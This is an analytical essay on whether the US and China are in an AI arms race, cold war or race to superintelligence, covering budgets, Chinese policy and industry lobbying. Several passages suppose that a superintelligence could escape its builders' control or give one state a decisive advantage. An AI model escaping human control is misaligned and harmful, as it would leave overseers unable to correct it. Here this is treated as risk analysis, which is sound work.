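# Talk of an AI Arms Race: How It Reaches Young People and What It Does to Policy and Public Fear

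## What do people mean by an AI arms race, an AI cold war or an AI hot war?

"AI arms race", "AI cold war" and "AI war" are names for the rivalry between states over artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China. Politicians, company executives, journalists and video makers all use them. In the older sense, an arms race is when rivals quickly build up weapons in response to each other. A cold war is a long hostile rivalry without direct fighting, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and a hot war is open armed conflict between states. People who apply these terms to AI tend to use them loosely and often mean several things at once.

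On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that supplied labelled data for training AI models and worked for the US Department of Defense. The advertisement pointed readers to a letter on Scale AI's website, in which he wrote that the country was in "a new kind of technological arms race". He said that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, that the Chinese government was spending about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use, and that the United States risked "falling and staying behind". He called for more public money for computing power and data, a task force on rules affecting the AI workforce, federal agencies ready for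 AI by 2027, cheap energy, and sector-by-sector regulation with testing of the most advanced models.

None of those remedies is a weapon. But Albergotti reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025) that Wang had long warned that a Chinese lead in AI could become a military advantage and make an actual war between the two countries more likely. So the "war" in the headline is a metaphor for an economic and technical contest, though the possibility of a real war is part of the concern. The slogan doesn't separate the claims behind it. A reader could accept the claim about Chinese models and reject the claim about staying behind for good, or want cheaper energy without believing in any race.

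Wang gave no source in the letter for the tenfold figure. He had also told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of the race story. The two figures may well measure different things, since the letter's figure covers only government money for adopting AI, but readers could not tell that from the advertisement.

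### Three contests under one word

The broadest contest is commercial and national competition in technology, in which companies and governments try to invent, sell and use AI sooner than others. National plans, heavy investment and firms' competition for customers and researchers are enough to show that this contest exists. Showing who is ahead is harder, because the quality of a country's best models, the number of businesses that use them and their effect on output can each point to a different leader. It is hardest to show that one country's gain is another's loss, because countries can benefit from the same technology, as Britain and Germany both did from electricity.

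Relative gains can still matter a lot. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine and looks back at the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land surface. A technology race can therefore determine who is powerful even if nobody sets out to build a weapon, though this one took place over a century and had no finishing line.

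Competition in military AI is narrower and concerns AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence to choosing and attacking targets. Scholars have a fairly strict test for calling this competition an "arms race". Scharre took his from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, under which two or more countries must increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for a build-up well above the usual rate.

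That test is hard to apply to AI because AI is software that may be part of almost anything a military buys, so analysts can't count it the way they count battleships and missiles. Including private investment makes total spending much larger, but the word "arms" then fits less well, since most of that money does not go into weapons. Scharre concluded that military AI spending at the time he wrote fell far short of an arms race, though he still thought the competition was dangerous. Checking whether his conclusion holds today would require newer budgets.

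The most dramatic contest is a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. According to Transformer, this idea spread in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 through three linked beliefs: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says advocates conclude from this that the race is inevitable and that attempts at international cooperation may be dangerously naive. The paper itself argues that such a race is self-defeating.

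A case for this kind of race needs evidence that AGI is within reach, that superintelligence would follow quickly, and that the leader could turn a technical lead into power over other states before they catch up, while keeping control of the system. The transition to superintelligence has to be quick because a slow one would let states and societies adapt, a possibility that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open. Nobody can observe any of this beforehand, so the evidence will be indirect.

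A race also "needs at least two competitors trying to win", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Whether a government counts as a competitor depends on what it does as well as what it announces. One sign would be a state gathering its computing power into a single programme, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

People often present evidence for one contest as evidence for another. On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that performed about as well as some leading American ones. Technology executives and policy analysts then said America must win the AI "race" or "war", as He and Heeks recount in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy papers. R1 was good evidence that Chinese firms had come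 close to American ones in one part of the technology competition, but it didn't show how fast China's military spending on AI was growing or whether Beijing had a superintelligence programme.

### Frames, securitisation and hype

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that stresses some features and so suggests a cause, a judgement or a remedy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". This frame stresses rivalry and time pressure, so people who accept it will tend to see speed as the remedy and safety rules as a handicap. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which leads to questions about cost, adoption and who still lacks access. Neither frame is simply false, but each leaves something out. For example, people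 who think of AI only as a technology like electricity may forget that armies can use it to pick targets.

People who reject the term "arms race" can also still worry about AI competition. In a 2019 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the cyber-security scholar Chris Demchak described AI as speeding up an existing competition between the United States and a rising China, and did not think it signaled a new arms race. She argued that people anxious about an AI arms race should be more concerned about what Chinese dominance in cyber power would do to the global order.

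Securitisation goes further than framing an issue as a contest. It presents the issue as a threat to national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites this proposal as a leading example of support for racing. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The comparison suggests that an AGI programme should not have to compete with other uses of public money or follow the usual rules, as research programmes ordinarily do.

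An issue may deserve to be treated as a security matter, even though "securitisation" can sound like an accusation. He and Heeks found several reasons in the literature for treating AI this way: most of it has both civilian and military uses, it spreads through daily life and is harder to contain within borders than a missile system, and states and defence contractors are already investing in it. Securitisation also happens outside the United States. Jinghan Zeng, a scholar in their review, argues that China's central government securitises AI to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. He and Heeks distinguish securitisation from militarisation, which is the use of military ideas and imagery. Wang's use of "war" where "competition" would have served is an example of militarisation.

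Hype means claims about AI's power, speed or danger that go beyond the evidence given for them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim had no solid basis and "was just being used as a sales pitch". The story is second-hand, from the New Yorker by way of Transformer, but it illustrates how an alarming claim about a rival can be used to support a request for money.

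Albergotti called it "simplistic" to view ideas like Wang's as self-interested hype, because the United States could suffer badly if it dismissed AI. He has a point, since someone who stands to profit from a warning can still be right. But even sincere people can exaggerate, and the importance of AI does not support every claim made about it. Wang's tenfold figure needs a source whether or not AI matters as much as he thinks.

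### Cold war, hot war, and two ways to connect AI with war

In the original Cold War, neither superpower could fight the other openly without risking its own ruin, so both stockpiled weapons and fought indirectly, through smaller conflicts and political disputes. An AI cold war, by analogy, is a long hostile rivalry over AI without direct fighting. Its signs would include export controls on chips, barriers between researchers, cyberattacks, and pressure on other countries to choose a side. Several of these exist, so the phrase is not absurd. But the analogy also suggests two closed blocs, and He and Heeks object that this misdescribes how AI capabilities are spread around the world. Beijing rejects the label as a smear, while accusing Washington of a "cold war mentality".

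An "AI hot war" can mean a war in which AI is used as a weapon or a war caused by rivalry over AI. People easily confuse the two, and claims about each require different evidence.

A war over territory might begin for reasons unrelated to AI and still involve AI on every side. The main worry then is speed. Militaries already automate some immediate defences, such as those protecting ships and bases from rockets and missiles. Scharre describes how this automation could spread, with each side automating more just to keep up, until commanders could no longer follow or stop the fighting. Some Chinese scholars have called this a battlefield "singularity", and some American scholars have called it "hyperwar". To judge such a claim, one looks at what armed forces have fielded and how much they leave to machines.

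Elon Musk had the other meaning in mind on 4 September 2017, when he tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo", as Gajanan reported in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III* (2017). Such a war could be fought entirely with conventional weapons. A supporter of this view has to show how rivalry would lead to an attack. For example, a government might strike because it fears a rival's lead, or grow bolder because of its own. Wang's warning about Chinese military advantage is of the second kind. Some critics in He and Heeks's review fear a third possibility, that warlike talk about AI becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

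### Where the vocabulary came from, 2015 to 2018

The phrase "AI arms race" first gained wide attention through a call to prevent one. On 28 July 2015, at a major AI conference, researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which now has more than 34,000 signatures. The letter described whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one as the "key question for humanity today". It was about weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and it expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. It warned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear arms, would need no costly or rare materials and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories named no country as the opponent and wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

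The subject widened two years later, when China's State Council, its cabinet, released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and also "a new engine of economic development". It aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan can be read in more than one way. The State Council wanted a first-mover advantage, stronger national defence and two-way transfer between civilian and military technology. It also wanted AI in elderly care and the courts, endorsed open-source sharing, and admitted that China lagged developed countries in basic theory and high-end chips. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that year.

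On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whichever country leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", in the wording of the Associated Press report *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017). He was giving a national "open lesson" for the start of the school year, and organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's account of the *National open lesson* (2017). The rest of his remark was less widely repeated. He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. Meyer, in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), complained that "more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Musk's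 tweet about a third world war came three days after the lesson.

By November of that year, researchers were studying the talk itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, and suggested that other ways of describing AI development might encourage cooperation.

Talk of an AI cold war came next, at first with Russia as the rival. On 29 January 2018, Straub wrote in *Artificial intelligence is the weapon of the next Cold War* that the world might be entering "another cold war, fueled by AI". His article, which also ran in The Conversation, dealt with Moscow, cyberattacks and nuclear deterrence. In September, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races, among many countries and some armed groups, because AI is a general-purpose technology.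 It contrasted this with the face-off between the United States and China that mainstream media suggested.

He and Heeks trace the exact term "AI cold war" to "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", an article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer published in Wired in October 2018. Straub had the idea nine months earlier, but He and Heeks leave him out of their history, perhaps because they excluded work on the United States and Russia from their academic search. Thompson and Bremmer wrote that talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was already pervasive in the American media by midsummer of 2018.

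## Is the United States in an AI arms race with China?

Chinese companies now build AI models nearly as good as the best American ones. Shortly after the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

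Hardly anyone disputes that American and Chinese companies compete closely in AI. People disagree about whether the two countries' militaries are in an arms race and whether their governments are racing to build superintelligence.

### Companies, chips and money

*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put American companies about six months ahead on their leading models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting Chinese progress, but both figures can be right. A lag in months measures how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do now. A gap in percent compares today's scores, and it shrinks as the best models approach a test's maximum score, even if the lag in months stays the same.

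The same estimate of a six-month gap can support both calm and alarm, because how much the gap matters depends on what the model is for. A hospital or a factory loses little by using a model that is half a year behind. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly may think half a year is decisive.

American companies still have better chips and more money. Volz and Metz call chips the country's "one undeniable advantage". James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, put American private investment in AI at almost three times China's and the number of American AI researchers at twice China's. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, raised around $2 billion from private funding and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. That comparison overstates the American lead, since Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba has far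 more money. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes American firms putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres in the hope of reaching AGI, and no Chinese company is known to be spending on that scale.

Chinese companies have done well without those advantages. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's international name), Alibaba and Moonshot all released or previewed important models between April and August 2026, while American-led restrictions kept the most advanced chips and chip-making machines out of China. The US government says part of this progress comes from "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model to imitate a rival's. If so, some Chinese firms need American models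 to copy and may find it easier to catch up than to overtake.

On other measures China may already lead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says China is outpacing the United States in spreading AI through its society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the world standard for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. They said this had pushed OpenAI and other American firms to reconsider their own policies. Lewis warns that with so many statistics available, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". He would judge companies by revenue and market share, and nations by national income and market share, because those reflect both performance and the ability to keep innovating. He also points out that nobody talked about an "internet arms race"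 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

### Military budgets and military AI

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre uses Michael Wallace's definition, described in the previous section, to argue against the label "arms race". He grants that the United States and China arguably meet two of Wallace's conditions, comparable strength and closely linked defence policies, but argues that they don't meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. In a classic arms race, such as the one between the British and German navies before the First World War, rivals spend a growing share of their wealth on arms, often without either gaining an advantage. Scharre calls the AI estimates crude, but they would have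 to be wrong by a very wide margin for the label to fit.

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. It grew about 31 percent a year, well above Wallace's 10 percent threshold for an arms race. But that threshold applies to a country's whole military budget, and a small item can grow fast without straining that budget. The 2024 request was also smaller than Bloomberg Government's estimate for 2020, presumably because the two count different things, so how large military AI spending looks depends on the source.

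The whole budget has grown too. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, recommended $1.07 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The committee called this the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history after inflation, though at 3.22 percent of national output it is still substantially below the Cold War average. Measured from 2020, the increase comes to about 6 percent a year before inflation, too little for an arms race in Wallace's sense. (The comparison is rough, since the bill leaves out nuclear weapons and military construction.)

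However, a seven-year average can hide a late jump. The committee complains that earlier requests failed to keep up with inflation and that growth in 2026 depended on one-time money, so a large part of the rise in regular spending comes at once. Judged on 2027 alone, the United States may well cross Wallace's threshold. The final figure was still undecided in August, when McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, wrote that three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the proposal.

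Even if the budget grew fast enough, that would not show that the United States is in an AI arms race with China. The committee justifies the money by pointing to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to American operations in 2026 that exposed thin stocks of munitions. The largest new sums go to kinds of weapons that Wallace would have known in 1979. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $47.2 billion for munitions and $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors, but adds only $170 million for air and missile defence software. Many of the missiles and drones will contain AI, but Congress is mainly buying weapons that it wanted anyway.

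In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department would put low-cost drones first if Congress did not approve an extra $350 billion. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to pay for them. Officials who would give up older weapons for autonomous ones clearly take the new technology seriously. But modernisation usually involves moving money from one kind of weapon to another, and Wallace distinguished modernisation from racing. Lackey (2026) complains of the opposite of a spending race. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, the White House had issued two of the most ambitious AI directives in American history within two weeks, but the Pentagon lacked the funding to match.

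The evidence about China's aims is better than the evidence about its spending. The Chinese armed forces have been shifting towards what they call "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military lawmakers and experts describe AI-enabled combat as "a focal point in major power competition", as He and Heeks report. Those words would fit an arms race, but a review of Chinese-language articles by military experts, also cited by He and Heeks, found that most saw serious barriers to using AI in the Chinese forces and thought the United States was ahead. A big American budget and ambitious Chinese doctrine are not enough to meet Wallace's test.

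Scharre still thinks the two countries are in a security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's term for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The pressure to automate combat just to keep up, described earlier, is a classic case. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, worried that states could face this pressure even if the machines made bad decisions. Scharre compares this to what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey each get faster and neither gains an advantage. Such a contest would not show up in defence budgets, because an army can hand more decisions to software without spending much more.

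His second worry is that armed forces will field AI before they have tested it properly. They have done this with other technology. Under pressure from schedules and funding deadlines at home, managers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later contributed to a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. A belief that China is about to field AI first would add to this kind of pressure.

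### How well the cold war comparison fits

The Cold War comparison fits the two governments' policies better than it fits the technology. He and Heeks list American export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, closer screening of investments, and industrial policy that serves strategic goals. American strategists also describe the contest as one between democracy and authoritarian rule, as their predecessors did with the Soviet Union. Both armed forces want AI, and scientists in both countries face tighter security rules when they work together. Volz and Metz wrote that some observers likened Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit in Washington to Cold War talks about nuclear weapons.

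Many critics in the literature that He and Heeks review reject the arms race comparison because they think it exaggerates China's strength. One counted 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China. Another recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when American officials based policy on Soviet leads that later proved fictional. That history is still a good reason to check alarming estimates, but the model count is out of date. He and Heeks limited their academic search to work published by 2024, and a reader who relied on the count today would underestimate Chinese companies.

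Their objection to dividing the world into two camps has held up better. In one study they cite, firms in the European Union held about as many AI-related patents as Chinese firms. Japan and South Korea are American allies, but both have been reluctant to back Washington's export controls in full, and South Korea's presidential adviser on AI wants a "sovereign AI" that depends on neither power. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations seeks AI cooperation with both the United States and China. However, "two camps" is now a fair description of the very top of the rankings. All the developers the Associated Press named in its account of Kimi K3's rise and fall were American or Chinese.

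Trade between the two countries is harder to reconcile with a cold war. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, and adds that AI development still lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including Americans.

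### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race narratives mentioned earlier, has made the best-known case that the United States is not in an AI arms race with China. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to use it to gain lasting dominance. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues that Beijing has not set out to achieve that goal, though he does not deny that the two countries compete or that China wants good AI.

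China's published plans support his view. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI across industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Because the plan doesn't name a specific path, the government is probably not in a hurry to build AGI.

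In practice, the Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. They add that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close and expect present methods to fall short of it. Beijing has also been loosening its hold on private business, which would be surprising if it were preparing a state-run crash programme. In April 2025, it passed a law to protect private companies.

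Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Most people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect it to come from "scaling", which means training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that real AGI must have a body and learn by acting in the physical world. That belief may also be convenient for a country short of advanced chips, and it makes racing to build the biggest data centre less attractive.

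These sources are closer to one well-argued case than to several independent confirmations. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and the Transformer article draws mainly on a paper he co-wrote with that article's author.

CSET most directly challenges the idea that the spread of ordinary AI applications in China proves Beijing has no interest in AGI. It agrees that American firms focus too narrowly on large language models, but says China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". According to CSET, the Chinese state backs several routes at once, including large models like DeepSeek's, AI modelled on the brain, links between brains and computers, and robots that learn from their surroundings. Its researchers say Chinese scientists have begun to combine practical AI with AGI research across a whole city.

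Chinese companies are more open about their goals than the Chinese government is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Citing foreign-policy analysts, Volz and Metz report that the US and Chinese governments both see the AI race as decisive for military, technological and economic power.

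Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds against most of this evidence, but in a narrower form. A state can fund AGI research for decades without racing, just as many states fund research on nuclear fusion. Showing that there is a race would require signs of hurry, such as emergency budgets, pooled chips, or leaders who say that coming second would be a disaster. CSET's evidence shows interest and patience. But "China is not racing" was a judgement about 2025 and early 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that top Chinese leaders wanted faster AI development and technological self-reliance, and that they also called for the risks to be controlled.

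It isn't obvious that the US government is racing to superintelligence either. The Trump administration wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", a line quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology, which makes the race a contest for customers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

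### Why some people would race anyway

The case for racing doesn't depend on China already racing. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Its warning was about AI in general, and in that respect it looks fairly prescient, because Chinese companies have since come much closer to American ones.

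Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful version of the argument in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". *The three main doctrines* sets out the reasoning in steps. Eventually, AI systems will be able to do most AI research. From then on, whoever has the best systems will improve them fastest, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader will then use those systems to invent weapons and defences that nobody else can match. Aschenbrenner thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that the advantage would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons. If he is right, a six-month lead provides little safety.

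Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He suggested this might turn the democracies' temporary lead into a "durable advantage".

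Aschenbrenner did not think China was already racing at full speed. He wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI". That possibility is the best answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh. The AI+ Initiative shows what Chinese officials wanted when they wrote it, but a government can change its mind quickly, and a rival that waits for proof may respond too late. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself calls it plausible that AI will one day let whoever is ahead keep that advantage indefinitely.

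Uncertainty can make the argument stronger. Even a small chance that superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else might lead a government to spend heavily to avoid losing the race, if losing would be terrible enough. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect for the same reason.

Several steps in this argument look weak. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it could prove decisive. Aschenbrenner also hoped that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this assumes a government that wants to do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether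 a superintelligence would share human aims. It adds that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States as well as defeat a foreign one.

### Racing for a prize that may not reward speed

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, rejects a common assumption on both sides of this debate, that it makes sense to race if others are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but asks whether going fast would get them what they want.

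She imagines a room of chess champions playing hard in a place where only checkers winners get prizes. They are playing chess, but it isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and anyone who wants a prize is playing the wrong game. In her second example, which is closer to AI, several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get its horse inside first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't find out what is in its own horse by watching how hard a neighbour pulls.

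Whether moving faster really brings an advantage matters because people use the race to excuse imposing serious risks on everyone else. They also use it to excuse not seeking an agreement, on the assumption that rivals will never slow down. Both excuses fail if speed brings no advantage and people are only acting as though it does.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that a supporter of racing has to show that trying to build AI that gives a decisive advantage is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even after rivals react. A bet that looks good in isolation can turn out to be a bad one once others respond.

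Racing could make the United States more likely to come first in AI and still lower its chance of a good result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a decisive advantage is possible, and that at a careful pace the United States has a 60 percent chance of getting there first and a 10 percent chance of then losing control of its system. Its chance of coming first and staying in control is 54 percent. If racing raises the chance of coming first to 80 percent but haste raises the chance of losing control to 35 percent, the chance of a good result drops to 52 percent. With these figures, racing improves the odds only if the chance of losing control stays below about a third. If China speeds up in response, so that the American chance of coming first stays at 60 percent while the risk of losing control is still 35 percent, the chance of a good result falls to 39 percent.

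The calculation treats a Chinese victory as equal in harm to losing control of a superintelligence. That favours racing, since many people would think losing control much worse. The calculation also shows why the insurance argument is weaker than it seems. If there is only a small chance that AI can become powerful enough to dominate the world, there is only a small chance that such AI can escape control. The low probability reduces both the expected benefit of winning and the expected harm from losing control, so it can't by itself be a reason to hurry.

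Grace hasn't shown that racing is unwise. She says herself that what superintelligence would do to whoever builds it is an open question, and someone confident of keeping AI under control could accept all of her reasoning and still race. Her argument is also much weaker for AI that falls short of superintelligence. A company that sells translation software, or an army that uses AI to order spare parts, knows fairly well what it is getting and often benefits from being early.

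### A verdict on each meaning

"Race" accurately describes the competition in technology and business. American companies have the best models and lead in chips and investment. Chinese companies are months behind, though China may well be ahead in putting AI to use. But no company or country wins outright. Kimi K3 was in third place only briefly, and the models that overtook it will be overtaken too.

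The two countries' armed forces are competing to use AI, but the evidence doesn't show an arms race as scholars define the term. Scharre's conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin than in 2021. If American defence spending kept growing for a few more years at a rate similar to that in the 2027 budget, China matched it, and each country's fear of the other drove the increases, the two would be in an arms race. Scharre's warning about speed may matter sooner, because armed forces could lose control of the pace of fighting without any unusual rise in spending.

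The claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence is the least well supported of the three. American companies are racing one another to build AGI, and some Chinese companies are trying to build it with less money. China's government funds AGI research but has not organised the country around building it first. The US government describes a race with China but allows advanced chips to be sold there. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* fairly says that the competition and the risks are real, but that key parts of the story need closer examination. If China's government began to pool the country's computing power, provide emergency funding and restrict what Chinese companies publish, there would be good reason to reconsider.

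## Who has pressed the race story on governments, and what has it changed?

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". If the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included an answer to any proposal to break up Facebook: American technology companies were a "key asset for America", and a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones.

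China had nothing to do with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but the race argument can be used against almost any proposed rule, because nearly every rule requires a company to spend time or money that a foreign rival might not have to spend. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists the supposed race with China among the key arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. However, bills to regulate technology companies usually fail in Congress, and the companies had other arguments too.

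Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The record since 2018 only partly supports her claim.

### What the companies asked for

The fullest history of this lobbying is in "When the Chips are Down", a paper in Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs, and the Transformer article based on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper, is a critic of the race story, so the history is written from that point of view.

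Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist, and paid for some of the research centres that, by the article's own account, shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The article lists the foundation's support for CSET and RAND, its funding of fellows in congressional offices and a $30 million grant to OpenAI. But it is noticeably harsher about the motives of the investors and companies around Donald Trump, and readers may want to allow for that.

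In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, pointed to China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the armed forces. Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries, and Alexandr Wang's Scale AI used the same warning about China to push for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into its forces fastest wins wars. In the same period Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million.

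The warnings may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove that they did. Esper was already looking for companies to work with, and a Pentagon that wanted AI for its own reasons might have bought from the same firms. "Up to $10 billion" is a ceiling, not a payment. The podcast Computer Says Maybe exaggerates when it says that "Beat China" brings "effectively blank checks" for military AI, since the Pentagon has lacked the money to carry out its own AI directives.

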